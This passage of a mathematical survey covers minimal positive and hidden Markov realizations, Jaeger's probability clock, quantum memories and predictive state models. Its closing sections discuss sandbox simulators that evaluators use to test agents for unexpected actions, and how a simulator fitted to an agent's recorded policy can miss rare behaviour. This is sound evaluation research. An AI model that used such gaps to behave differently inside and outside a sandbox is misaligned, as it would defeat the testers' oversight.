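The readings don't have to include exact zeros either. Czaja and colleagues slightly increased the coefficient of the fastest mode, which made every reading positive, and found that the smallest model still needs at least N/2 compartments if the increase is small enough. In practice, this matters only if the sensor is very precise. For N = 10, the first reading is about 1.17 million and the final one is 1, so a sensor with an error of one part in 100,000 of its range would miss the dip completely.

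Discrete steps also contribute to the gap. If a drug flows continuously, a little of it reaches every connected compartment at once, so a reading cannot fall to exactly zero and then recover. H. Maeda and colleagues proved in 1977 that there is no gap, meaning the number of compartments equals the order, if the network contains no closed loop. This result covers two models common in clinical medicine, one with compartments in a row and one with a central compartment connected to all the others.

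### How far the general answer has come

For many responses of order three, the first three readings show whether three compartments are enough. Benvenuti gives the conditions for distinct real factors p₁, p₂ and p₃, where p₁ is positive and has the largest absolute value, and the sum of all three is nonnegative. When neither p₂ nor p₃ is positive, three compartments are enough if the first three readings are nonnegative.

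If p₂ + p₃ is at least zero, the conditions are stricter. The first reading, h₁, must be nonnegative, and the second, h₂, must be at least a multiple of h₁ that depends on the factors and is often zero. The third must be at least h₂²/h₁ when h₂/h₁ is below the smaller of p₂ and p₃, and at least (p₂ + p₃)h₂ − p₂p₃h₁ otherwise. The response for N = 4 fails only the last condition, because its third reading is zero and would have to be at least 36/51, or about 0.71.

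The coefficient of the 0.4 mode in that response is −25. Raising it while keeping the other two coefficients fixed eventually reduces the number of compartments needed to three. Benvenuti and Farina say this happens at −16, but their conditions put the threshold at −100/7, or about −14.3. At −15, the third reading is 1.6, but it would have to be at least 1.64 for three compartments to suffice.

Two cases of order three were still open in Benvenuti's survey, one where p₂ and p₃ have opposite signs and a negative sum, and one where they are a complex pair. For higher orders there were only upper and lower bounds and results for special classes. The bounds can differ by several compartments, as in one worked example of order ten where the smallest model has between 13 and 17. The survey concludes that no general characterization of the minimum exists and that one still seems far away.

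More recent work has made the search easier for some responses. Taghavian and Sjölund (2025), in *Minimal positive Markov realizations*, consider models in which a dose moves along a chain of compartments and the last one can return material to any of them. The sensor weights are the first readings of the response. A linear program, which computers solve quickly, determines whether such a model exists for a given number of compartments. The size of the smallest such model is only an upper bound on the number of compartments needed, because another layout may need fewer. The method also requires the response to have exactly one positive factor, so it can't directly handle Benvenuti and Farina's family, which has three.

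Altafini (2016), in *Minimal eventually positive realizations of externally positive systems*, keeps the size equal to the order by relaxing the sign condition. A may have negative entries, but all its powers beyond a certain point must be positive. After a dose, the simulated amounts may be negative for a limited time. If the evaluator reads the sensor only once every so many steps, the same number of compartments holding only nonnegative amounts is enough. For N = 4, for example, the response at odd steps is 51, 0, 0.48 and 0.9024, which meets Benvenuti's conditions for three compartments. Altafini's construction does not always succeed, and it is only a conjecture that every nonnegative response with a single slowest mode has an eventually positive model whose size equals its order.

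In principle, a computer can find the smallest number of compartments. *The Complexity of Minimal Positive Realization* (Liu, 2026) shows that a model with n compartments reproduces a response of order d if and only if it matches the first d + n readings. To test three compartments on the response for N = 4, the computer must decide whether fifteen nonnegative unknowns can produce six given readings. Once Farina's test has shown that a finite model exists, the computer can try three compartments, then four, and so on until it succeeds.

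Each of these decisions can be very slow, however. Liu proves that the problem, like nonnegative rank, is complete for the existential theory of the reals. It remains complete for systems with one input and one output, even if the response fades and has a finite positive realization, and the only question is whether the number of compartments can equal the order.

The proof uses responses of order n whose first nonzero reading comes at step n. With n compartments, the material must pass through all of them in a single chain, and the designer can choose only the flows back to earlier compartments. Deciding whether some choice of these flows gives the right later readings can be as hard as deciding whether any given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. Liu gives two five-compartment models with different return flows and exactly the same response, so even an exact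 response and the correct number of compartments may not determine how the compartments are connected.

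## A process of rank three that no finite hidden Markov model produces

The compartment response 1 + cos(k − 1) never repeats, and no finite number of compartments can produce it, although an ordinary linear model can do so with a state of only three numbers. Similarly, a random world may have a Hankel matrix of rank three, so that a signed model with a state of three numbers generates its observations exactly, even though no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can.

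### The probability clock

Jaeger built an example he called the "probability clock". At each step it shows one of two symbols, here called tick and break. The signed model stores three numbers (x, y, z), which start at (3/4, 0, 1/4). Their sum is the probability of the sequence of symbols shown so far.

- A tick halves the three numbers and rotates the pair (y, z) by one radian, about 57 degrees. The new numbers are 0.5x, 0.270y + 0.421z and −0.421y + 0.270z.
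- A break returns the numbers to a multiple of (3/4, 0, 1/4). The multiple is 0.5x + 1.151y + 0.309z, which is the probability that the tick leaves over.

After n ticks in a row, the three numbers are 3/4, (sin n)/4 and (cos n)/4, all divided by 2ⁿ. Hence

P(n ticks) = (3 + sin n + cos n) / (4 × 2ⁿ),

and the chance of another tick is the ratio of two successive values:

| Ticks since the last break | Chance of another tick |
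|---|---|
| 0 | 0.548 |
| 1 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.792 |
| 6 | 0.599 |
| 7 | 0.436 |
| 8 | 0.325 |
| 9 | 0.323 |
| 10 | 0.620 |

The chance rises and falls about once every six ticks and stays between 0.30 and 0.83. It never repeats exactly, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational, so no number of ticks adds up to a whole number of turns.

The rank is at most three because the model stores three numbers. It is exactly three because the 3×3 block of the Hankel matrix indexed by histories and futures of zero, one and two ticks has a nonzero determinant, −0.0009. The process has infinitely many predictive states, since every run length gives different predictions.

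### Why a finite model settles into a cycle

Suppose a hidden Markov model with N states produced the clock. Let M be the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of showing a tick while moving from one state to another. These entries cannot be negative, and the probability of n ticks in a row depends on the n-th power of M.

Divide the states into groups, so that two states share a group if a run of ticks can lead from each to the other. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, as for the compartments, each group's largest eigenvalues are a positive number ρ times the solutions of zʰ = 1, with h no greater than N. (A group may also consist of one state that never repeats, but it has no lasting effect.)

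1. The probability of a long run is a sum of terms, each an eigenvalue to the n-th power times a polynomial in n. In the long run, only the eigenvalues with the largest ρ matter, among the groups that the model can reach. Their terms cannot all cancel, because the probability that enters such a group shrinks no faster than ρⁿ.
2. Let L be the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, N. The L-th power of each of these largest eigenvalues is ρ^L, so their rotations disappear for an observer who looks only at every L-th step.
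3. Along the run lengths r, r + L, r + 2L and so on, the chance of another tick therefore approaches a fixed limit. The model as a whole approaches a cycle of at most L values.
4. In L steps the clock rotates by L radians, which is not a whole number of turns. At the run lengths r, r + L, r + 2L and so on, its angles come arbitrarily close to every point on the circle. The chance of another tick keeps moving between 0.30 and 0.83 and has no limit, so the model cannot match it.

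If the angle is a rational fraction of a turn, a finite model exists, but it can be very large. Jaeger points out that the model needs at least k states, where k is the smallest number of ticks that makes a whole number of turns. For example, 7/44 of a turn is 0.9996 radians, almost the original angle. A clock with this angle still has rank three but needs 44 states. That many are enough because the simulator can count ticks from 0 to 43 and start again.

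No finite hidden Markov model reproduces this process exactly, but a small one can be so accurate that an agent would hardly notice the difference. Forty ticks in a row have a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹³, so a simulator that counts correctly up to 40 and approximates beyond that would almost never need the approximation.

### Heller's condition

Before Jaeger's clock, Martin Fox and Herman Rubin in 1968, and S. W. Dharmadhikari and M. G. Nadkarni in 1970, described processes of finite rank that no finite hidden Markov model produces. Their processes have infinitely many states, the whole numbers. From zero, the process jumps to ℓ with probability λ^ℓ sin²(ℓα/2) and then counts down one step at a time. The observer sees only whether the number is zero. Jaeger traces a slightly different version of his own clock to a 1965 paper by Alex Heller.

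That paper also settled, in principle, which signed models have an equivalent hidden Markov model. A signed model has one exactly when there is a polyhedral cone that contains the starting vector, contains no vector with a negative sum, and is mapped into itself by every symbol's matrix. This is like the cone condition for compartments, but with one matrix for each symbol. The edges of the cone serve as the hidden states.

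For the clock, dividing y and z by x turns each vector into a point in a plane. The starting point lies at distance 1/3 from the centre, and every tick rotates the plane by one radian. The cone required by the condition would become a polygon that this rotation maps into itself and therefore, as with the ring of four compartments, onto itself, corner to corner. Some number of ticks would then return a corner to where it started, which is impossible with rotations of one radian. A disc satisfies every requirement except being a polygon, which proves that the signed model gives no negative probabilities.

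In two dimensions, every such cone has only two edges, so every process of rank two has a finite hidden Markov model. Three is therefore the smallest rank at which a process can lack one.

The same picture shows that a small change to the clock removes the impossibility. All the clock's states lie within 1/3 of the centre, but a point gives valid probabilities up to a distance of about 0.42. A regular polygon with 23 corners fits between the circles with these two radii. If each tick also moves the point 1% closer to the centre, it maps this polygon into itself, so 23 hidden states reproduce the altered clock exactly. If the shrinkage is one part in a million, 2,222 hidden states are enough.

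The obstacle also disappears if the rule can change with time, as Rosas and colleagues allow. A regular pentagon fits between the two circles, and the designer can rotate it by one radian per step. Each tick then takes a corner to the matching corner of the rotated pentagon, and a break leads to a random corner with suitable probabilities. Five states reproduce the original clock exactly, but the simulator also has to keep count of the steps since the start, and that count grows without limit.

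Brian Anderson objected in 1999 that Heller's condition only restates the problem, because no standard algorithm finds the cone or shows that there is none. Tarski's procedure can decide whether a model with a given number of states exists, but a designer who tries one state, then two, and so on will search forever if no number works. Anderson gave conditions under which a suitable cone exists and a way to construct it, but he assumed that the process has a hidden Markov model.

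Vidyasagar looked for conditions on the process alone. He proved that a process has a hidden Markov model if it meets four conditions:

- Its Hankel matrix has finite rank.
- It is *α-mixing*, which means roughly that events far apart in time are almost independent.
- It is *ultra-mixing*. Given the next l symbols, the probabilities of the symbols just before them hardly change when an observer also learns what comes later, and the largest possible change goes to zero as l grows.
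- A technical condition holds: the probability vectors that describe different strings accumulate at only finitely many points, all of them away from the boundary of the set of valid vectors.

Conversely, a hidden Markov model that satisfies a consistency condition and another technical condition produces a process with the first three properties. Vidyasagar therefore calls these properties "almost" necessary and sufficient.

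The clock fails the third condition. Suppose an observer arrives long after the start, sees l ticks in a row, and estimates the chance that the symbol before them was also a tick. This chance keeps rising and falling as l grows, so a few more ticks can always change the estimate noticeably. The 44-state clock fails for the same reason even though it has a finite model, so ultra-mixing is not necessary for a finite model to exist.

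### Why nobody can check every signed model

The disc shows that Jaeger's clock is valid at an angle of one radian. His paper also presented the construction for other angles, but at some of them the model gives negative "probabilities". With two radians per tick, for example, the chance of a third tick after two ticks is 1.158, and the chance of a break is −0.158. The mistake went unnoticed for more than a decade until Mingjie Zhao found it, as Jaeger reports in *An improved probability clock* (2012). Starting from (0.9, 0, 0.1) instead fixes the problem for every angle.

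In general, no algorithm can detect such mistakes, because the problem is connected to a domino puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every set of dominoes. Each domino in a given set has a string of 1s and 2s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The puzzle is to decide whether some row of these dominoes, with as many copies of each as needed, reads the same along the top as along the bottom.

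A designer can turn any set of dominoes into a signed model. The model outputs dominoes one at a time, and after any of them it may output "stop" and start over. The top row, read in base 3, gives a number U, and the bottom row gives a number V. Adding a domino multiplies each number by a power of three and adds a constant, where U and V have their own powers and constants. The new values of 1, U, V, U², UV and V² are therefore weighted sums of the old ones, as a signed model requires.

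The designer can now make the weight of "stop" proportional to 2(U − V)² − 1. This weight is negative if the two rows match and positive if they differ, because U − V is then a nonzero integer. Scaling the weight down at every step keeps it small, and a second stopping symbol can take up the remaining probability. The model gives a negative "probability" exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that could check every signed model for negative values would also solve every domino puzzle.

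A program can still try all strings in order of length, and it will find a negative value if there is one, but there is no general rule for when it can stop looking. By contrast, Jaeger's *OOM tutorial* gives a method for deciding whether two valid signed models are equivalent, by reducing both to minimal size and then looking for a change of coordinates that turns one into the other. Vidyasagar cites a proof by Eduardo Sontag that no algorithm can decide in general whether a Hankel matrix has finite rank.

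A designer can avoid the problem by choosing a cone first and then building matrices that map it into itself. *Norm observable operator models* instead replaces the sum with a nonlinear function of the vector. For example, if the probability is the squared length of the vector, it can't be negative. Quantum mechanics computes probabilities the same way.

### Clocks with a quantum memory

A quantum memory with d levels has d states that a measurement can always tell apart. It can also be in a *superposition* of them, described by a vector of d numbers that may be negative or complex and whose squared sizes add up to one. In the simplest models, each observation has a matrix. Multiplying the vector by that matrix gives a new vector, whose squared length is the probability of the observation. Rescaled to length one, the new vector describes the memory after that observation.

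*Learning Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2017) describes a clock of this kind, due to Zhao and Jaeger, that needs only two levels. A tick multiplies the first number in the clock's memory by 0.6 and then rotates the pair by 0.6 radians. A break keeps only the first number, multiplied by 0.8. After a break the memory is (1, 0) and the chance of a tick is 0.36. The chance is then 0.564, 0.991, 0.838 and 0.585 after one, two, three and four ticks. No finite hidden Markov model produces this clock either, and those trained on its data fitted poorly. A learned two-level quantum model predicted as well as the original.

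This process also has rank three. If the two numbers are p and q, then p², pq and q² form a signed model, because each observation turns each of them into a weighted sum of the three.

*Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (2025) notes that every finite hidden Markov model has an equivalent finite quantum model. In *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process*, Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter (2022) found a three-level quantum memory, or *qutrit*, that produces the processes of Fox, Rubin, Dharmadhikari and Nadkarni. No finite hidden Markov model produces these processes, so finite quantum memories can produce strictly more processes than finite hidden Markov models. The same paper shows that some processes of rank three have no finite quantum model.

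Fanizza and colleagues also use cones in their proof. A hidden Markov model must have a cone with flat sides, but a quantum model may have one with curved sides, such as a cone over a disc, provided that finitely many polynomial inequalities describe it. They constructed signed models that allow only one cone, whose boundary follows an exponential curve or a power curve that no such inequalities can describe. A signed model with three numbers generates these processes exactly, but no finite classical or quantum memory does.

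### A clock with three actions

None of these clocks has actions. In *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality*, Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026) added actions and rewards to the process of Fox, Rubin, Dharmadhikari and Nadkarni.

After each reset, the world secretly draws a lifetime. The lifetime is ℓ with probability λ^ℓ sin²(ℓα/2) for ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and zero with the remaining probability. Here λ is at most 1/2, and α is not a rational multiple of π. The agent has three actions:

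- *Wait* lets the clock run for one step. The agent sees a tick if the clock survives. Otherwise it sees a break and the clock resets.
- *Probe* has the same chance of a tick, but the clock resets either way.
- *Maintain* resets the clock without testing it.

The numerical examples use λ = 0.4 and α = π/√2. With these values, the chance of a tick is 0.456 just after a reset, and 0.295, 0.247, 0.931, 0.230 and 0.361 after one to five ticks, respectively. It keeps varying between 0.16 and 1 and never settles into a cycle.

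The rewards make the best action depend on this pattern. Maintain always gives −η, where η is small. Probe gives 1 − λ − η after a tick and −λ − η after a break. Both actions reset the clock, so the expected value of Probe minus that of Maintain is the chance of a tick minus λ. Wait always gives −(1 + η) and is never the best choice. Probe is therefore best when the chance of a tick is above λ, and Maintain is best when it is below.

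Lumbreras and colleagues look at the history in which the agent always waits and always sees a tick. As in the proof for Jaeger's clock, the model's prediction at every L-th step approaches a constant, while the true chance keeps covering its whole range. Write f(x) for the true chance when the clock's angle is x. The average error in the long run is then at least

κ = the minimum over c of (1/2π) ∫ |f(x) − c| dx, with x from 0 to 2π.

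The best constant is c = λ, because f is above λ for half of all angles and below it for the other half. For λ = 0.4 and α = π/√2, the average excess above λ is 0.1660 and the average shortfall below it is 0.0816, so κ is about 0.248. A one-state model that always gives a tick a probability of 0.4 achieves this error, and no model with finite memory does better in the long run on this history.

The largest error among the three estimated action values at each step also averages at least 0.248. The estimated value of acting optimally is off by at least 0.166. Either the difference between the model's estimated values for its two best actions becomes arbitrarily small at times when the true difference is at least 0.3, or the model recommends a wrong action at least half the time and loses at least 0.0816 per decision on average. These bounds do not depend on the number of states or on how strongly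 the agent discounts later rewards.

A single qutrit reproduces this world exactly. After the first tick, it uses only two of its levels, and each further tick rotates their relative phase by α. The model applies a fixed distortion before each rotation and undoes it afterwards, which makes the chance of a tick depend on the phase. Between successive ticks, the distortion and its inverse cancel, so the rotations add up. Every reset prepares the same starting state.

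### What finite classical memory excludes

In this theorem, a classical model has N hidden states and the same transition probabilities at every step, and it keeps no other record of the past. This covers any ordinary computer with a fixed amount of memory, including one that runs a neural network. The theorem excludes several other ways of running the simulation:

- A simulator could store the number of ticks since the last reset in a counter that grows without limit.
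- It could update a signed model with unlimited precision.
- It could reread a complete log of the interaction.
- It could get the step number from outside. A one-state program that looks up the right chance for step t would then make no errors on the all-tick history, though it would fail after the first reset.

The bound also applies only to the late part of an extremely unlikely history. With λ = 0.4, the chance of 100 ticks in a row is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, whatever the actions. A simulator that counts the ticks with 100 states is exact up to that point, and one with a 64-bit counter is exact, apart from rounding, for about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ticks. Lumbreras and colleagues give every step of the history equal weight because a rare situation may be critical for safety. If errors are instead weighted by how often they occur, a larger memory can make the expected error as small as the designer wants.

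In their numerical tests, errors appear later as the memory grows. One simulator uses 100 states and replaces the clock's rotation with a rational fraction of a turn, such as 35/99. With q angles, such a model stays accurate for a number of steps roughly proportional to q². They also fitted hidden Markov models directly to the tick probabilities, weighting each run length by how often it occurs. These models eventually gave constant predictions. The 100-state model settled at 0.383, just below the threshold of 0.4, and so always recommended Maintain. The 18-state and 479-state models settled just above the threshold and always recommended Probe, which is about half as costly. A larger model can therefore make worse decisions in the long run, even if it predicts the common histories better.

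The quantum advantage is smaller when the simulator is allowed small errors. Sundar and Elliott (2026), in *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents*, compressed quantum models of another resettable clock. In their search, a classical model needed eleven states to match the accuracy of a four-level quantum memory. Noise may narrow the gap further, because the qutrit is exact only if its rotations are perfect. Lumbreras and colleagues leave the effect of realistic noise to later work.

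## A world that an agent can hold still or reset

No finite classical memory can reproduce the three-action clock. A simulator can also need infinite memory for a world with only two hidden states, if it has to predict the observations as well as generate them. The size of the predictive model then depends on which actions the agent might take.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes a world that consists of one hidden bit. At each step the agent either *resets* the bit, replacing it with the result of a fair coin toss, or *holds* it, leaving it unchanged. The agent then sees a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability between 0 and 1/2, here taken to be 0.2.

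A simulator for this world stores the bit, sets it by a coin toss when the agent resets, and shows the wrong value one time in five. It has two states, and one would not be enough because successive readings depend on each other. If a reset shows 1, a hold immediately afterwards shows 1 with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 0.32 if the reset shows 0. The rank and the hidden-state count are therefore both two.

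### What an observer can know about the bit

An observer who sees only the actions and readings has to estimate the bit. Let p be the probability that it is 1, given everything so far. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p). They start at 1 with each coin toss. Every reading of 1 multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every reading of 0 divides them by 4. If d is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s since the last coin toss, then

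p = 4^d / (1 + 4^d),

and a hold will show 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6p.

| Readings since the last coin toss | d | Probability that the bit is 1 | Chance that a hold shows 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (start of the run) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.985 | 0.791 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.996 | 0.798 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

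The last column approaches 0.8 but never reaches it, and its value is different for each d. Every whole number d is therefore a separate predictive state, so there are infinitely many predictive states.

The two-coin machine also had infinitely many predictive states, but its observer could not influence which ones came up the way the agent can here. A reset always brings d back to 1 or −1, and only an agent that keeps holding can reach the distant states.

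### Predictions as a state

In reinforcement learning, *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman and Sutton, 2001) proposed describing the state of a world entirely by predictions about future observations, conditional on future actions. *Learning Predictive State Representations* (Singh, Littman and colleagues) defines a *test* as a sequence of actions and observations. The test succeeds if all the observations occur when the agent takes all the actions. A *predictive state representation* stores the success probabilities of a few chosen tests and computes all other predictions from them.

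For the hold-and-reset world, one number is enough. Let q be the success probability of the test "hold, see 1". The simulator starts with q = 0.5 and updates it as follows:

- After a hold that shows 1, q becomes (q − 0.16)/q.
- After a hold that shows 0, q becomes 0.16/(1 − q).
- After a reset, q becomes 0.68 if the reading is 1 and 0.32 if it is 0.

If q starts at 0.5, a hold that shows 1 raises it to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, and a second raises it to 0.52/0.68 = 0.765, as in the table. The rules work because the longer test "hold, see 1, hold, see 1" succeeds with probability q − 0.16 after any history.

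In the linear version, the state consists of the predictions for "hold, see 1" and "hold, see 0", which are q and 1 − q. The prediction for the longer test is 0.84 times the first minus 0.16 times the second. Because one weight is negative, this is a signed model. The number of predictions equals the rank, so the smallest POMDP never has fewer states than there are predictions, as Littman and Sutton prove.

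Two histories belong to the same predictive state if they lead to the same predictions for every test. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) call the machine with these states an *ε-transducer* in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*. For the hidden bit, this machine has infinitely many states, although two numbers describe each one.

Barnett and Crutchfield also prove that the ε-transducer is the smallest machine that sorts histories into classes and predicts the future as well as the full history does. Any such machine must keep histories with different predictions in separate classes, since merging them would lose information. Its classes can therefore only subdivide the ε-transducer's predictive states, apart from events of probability zero. So the ε-transducer has the lowest entropy of all such machines, whatever inputs it receives, and no other machine achieves this for every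 input.

Their paper contains another two-state world with infinitely many predictive states. In one hidden state, the world copies its input to its output, then stays or switches with equal probability. In the other, it either copies the input and stays, or inverts the input and switches back. Recording the hidden state takes one bit. Recording the current predictive state takes more, but still only about 2.71 bits on average, because the world rarely reaches most of its predictive states. For the hold-and-reset world, this second average depends on the agent and grows without limit as the agent holds for longer.

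### Why every predictive model shrinks to the same machine

Barnett and Crutchfield compared the ε-transducer with other ways of sorting histories. Rosas and colleagues extended the comparison to transducers whose states may also involve chance. They call a model *predictive* if its state contains only information about the past, so someone who knows the full history learns nothing more about future observations from the state. Their Theorem 3 shows that merging equivalent states in any predictive model produces the ε-transducer.

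Suppose a predictive model can be in state s after history h. The forecast given both s and h equals the forecast given s alone, because the model's future depends on the past only through s. It also equals the forecast given h alone, because the model is predictive. Every state that can follow h therefore has the same forecast as h, and merging states with equal forecasts leaves exactly one for each predictive state.

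For example, a designer might start with an unnecessarily detailed model of the bit, in which two kinds of 1 behave alike. An observer's belief then consists of three probabilities. Many of these triples differ only in how they divide the probability between the two kinds of 1, and merging them gives the whole numbers d again. For the deck of cards, by contrast, merging gave three states or five, depending on the starting model. It could give three only because the starting model in that case, the physical order of the cards, was not predictive.

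The two-state simulator isn't predictive either. Before the first reading, the probability of a 1 given the history is 0.5. Given the stored bit as well, it is either 0.8 or 0.2, so the bit contains information about the future that no reading has yet revealed. This does no harm in a sandbox, because the agent can't see the bit and averaging over its two values gives the correct probability of 0.5. The simulator doesn't need to infer the bit from the readings because it drew the bit itself.

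An evaluator who only wants to generate observations can therefore ignore the infinite model. To also check what the agent could have known, the evaluator can compute d from the log after the run, without building it into the simulator.

Running the predictive model instead takes slightly more memory here. In a run of 1,000 steps, d stays between −1,000 and 1,000, which takes 11 bits instead of one. The increase can be larger in other worlds. If every history leads to a different belief, the number of predictive states doubles with every yes-or-no observation. Rosas and colleagues note that the beliefs about a finite hidden model can form intricate fractal patterns, which makes approximate methods important for studying them.

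Approximating the predictive model can introduce errors that the two-state simulator does not have. Suppose a designer stops counting at d = 5 and d = −5, which leaves eleven states. At the upper limit, the chance of another 1 is 0.7994, very close to the correct value. But a run of unlikely readings can now carry the count from one end to the other. If the agent keeps holding, the simulated world switches between showing mostly 1s and mostly 0s about once every 2,300 steps. A held bit never changes, so an agent that holds for long enough could detect the difference.

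### A controller that never holds more than twice

The infinite count assumes that the agent might hold for any length of time. Baltieri and colleagues connect the world to a simple controller that never does. It has three modes:

1. In mode α it resets the bit and goes to β.
2. In mode β it holds. If the reading is 1 it goes to γ, and if the reading is 0 it returns to α.
3. In mode γ it holds once more and returns to α.

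The world and the controller together form a *joint process*, which produces a sequence of actions and readings without any input from outside. An observer who wants to predict this sequence needs to distinguish only five situations:

| Mode | Readings since the reset | Next action | Probability that the bit is 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | irrelevant | reset | irrelevant | 0.5 |
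| β | 1 | hold | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| β | 0 | hold | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| γ | 1, 1 | hold | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| γ | 0, 1 | hold | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In mode α the old bit no longer matters, because the controller is about to replace it.

Baltieri and colleagues then define a *support-restricted* model of the world, which covers only the actions the controller might take. After any other action, such as a hold in mode α, the model outputs a failure symbol from then on. It has six predictive states, the five above plus a "sink" for failures. Restricting the controller to readings the world can produce makes no substantive difference, because a noisy reading can always be 0 or 1.

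These results concern predictive states. The number of hidden states, which matters for a sandbox, changes in the opposite direction:

| Model | Hidden-state count | Predictive-state count |
|---|---|---|
| World, with any actions | 2 | infinite |
| Controller | 3 | 3 |
| World and controller together | 5 | 5 |
| World restricted to the controller's actions, with sink | 6 | 6 |

In the last three rows, the predictions from the predictive states are linearly independent, so the rank equals the predictive-state count and no smaller generator exists. The restriction reduces the predictive-state count from infinity to six but triples the number of hidden states, because the restricted model must track the controller's mode as well as the bit to output the failure symbol at the right moments. If the evaluator does not need the failure symbol, the original two-state simulator is enough to run this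 controller.

### How the restricted states follow from the joint ones

Baltieri and colleagues prove in general that the joint model determines the restricted model. Two histories that give the same predictions for the joint process also lead to the same restricted state. Each restricted state other than the sink is therefore one joint state or several merged, so the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model.

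After any history, the joint model gives a probability for each pair of next action and reading. Summing these over the readings gives the probability that the agent takes a particular action. If that probability is zero, the restricted model fails. If it is positive, dividing the joint probability by it gives the probability of each reading after that action. Two histories with the same joint predictions therefore give the same results. Their joint predictions still match after the same action and reading are added to both, so the argument can be repeated for futures of any length.

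The division removes information about how often the agent takes each action and keeps only whether it ever takes that action. Suppose an agent holds with probability 0.9 on odd steps and 0.1 on even steps. A joint model has to distinguish odd from even steps, but the restricted model does not, because both actions are possible at every step.

The saving is also fragile, because the restricted model stays finite only if some probabilities are exactly zero. If the three-mode controller took the wrong action at random once in a million steps, both actions would be possible after every history, and holds could have any length. The restricted model would then be the full world again, with infinitely many predictive states.

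There is no similar theorem for the unrestricted world, because the joint model can discard information that matters only after actions the agent never takes. Six sequences of readings bring the controller back to mode α, and the joint model treats them all alike. If the controller held at that point instead of resetting, the real world would treat them differently:

| Readings since the last reset | Chance that an unexpected hold shows 1 |
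|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.791 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.68 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.68 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.32 |
| 0, 0 | 0.235 |

A designer might replace the failure symbol with a fair coin toss so the simulation can continue. The toss would be right on average, but right for the particular history only after the readings "1, 0", which make up 16% of the controller's cycles.

More recordings of the same controller would not help. A second world could be identical to the first except that a third hold in a row always shows 0. The controller never holds three times in a row, so it produces the same joint process in both worlds, and the two cannot be distinguished from its recordings. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned from an agent's recorded behaviour may describe only the world and the agent together, not how the world would respond to other actions.

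Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beliefs in Feedback* that any process of two interleaved sequences can be generated by two transducers, each of which receives the other's output as its input. They also trained transformers on such sequences and found that the networks represented their beliefs about the two transducers separately. A linear readout of the networks' internal activity explained at least 99.2% of the variance in each belief. But the recorded process does not determine how the world's transducer responds to inputs that never occur. For the three-mode controller, either of the two worlds just described could be that transducer.

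### When a smaller sandbox is safe

For other agents and worlds, fitting the sandbox to the policy does save memory. An agent that resets the bit at every step sees independent fair coin tosses, so its simulator needs only one state. The saving is far larger for the robot with a full deck of cards. A simulator that works for any possible robot needs about 500 trillion states, but a simulator for a robot that shuffles at every step needs only one.

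Each of these small simulators stops being accurate at the first unexpected action. If the agent holds the bit after a reset, the new reading should match the previous one 68% of the time, but in the one-state sandbox it matches only 50% of the time. The one-state deck fails in the same way once the robot stops shuffling. From then on, the test measures how the agent behaves in a different world from the one the sandbox was meant to simulate.

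That is a serious limitation, because evaluators often run tests to find out whether an agent will do something unexpected. Rosas and colleagues give the handling of edge cases and novel situations as a main reason for using sandboxes. A simulator that covers only the agent's usual behaviour assumes that the agent will do nothing unexpected. The failure symbol helps a little, since it shows that the agent has left its policy, and when, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done next or how much damage would have followed.

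Whether a designer can safely leave an action out of the model depends on why the action doesn't occur. Baltieri and colleagues list several possible reasons, including the agent's body, a filter that blocks certain actions, and the agent's own policy. The designer can leave the action out without risk if the hardware makes it impossible, or if a filter reliably blocks it both in the sandbox and after deployment. The same is true if the agent is a small program like the three-mode controller, whose rules the designer can read in full. But if the only evidence is that the agent has not taken the action so far, leaving it out risks being wrong about the agent's future behaviour, because a finite record can easily miss rare actions.

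There is no reason to make that bet for the hidden bit, because the two-state simulator responds correctly to every sequence of actions and is smaller than the six-state restricted model. An evaluator who compared only predictive models would find that the unrestricted one needs infinitely many states and the restricted one needs six, and might choose the restricted one.

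## Different hidden worlds with the same observations

The hold-and-reset world has only one two-state simulator, apart from swapping the names of its states. For many other worlds, the observations determine how many hidden states a simulator needs, but not what those states are or how the agent's actions change them. A feature of the hidden world is *identifiable* if the observation statistics determine it, up to a relabelling of the states.

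### Two models of one process

In this example, a world without actions shows 0 or 1 at each step. One simulator has a "high" state, which shows 0 with probability 0.6, and a "low" state, which shows 0 with probability 0.4. It starts in each state with probability 1/2. Another simulator shows 0 with probability 0.62 in its high state and 0.4 in its low state, and starts in high with probability 5/11 and in low with probability 6/11. The table gives the joint probability of each symbol and next state.

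| Model | Present state | 0, then high | 0, then low | 1, then high | 1, then low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | high | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60/40 | low | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 62/40 | high | 0.491 | 0.129 | 0.182 | 0.198 |
| 62/40 | low | 0.091 | 0.309 | 0.182 | 0.418 |

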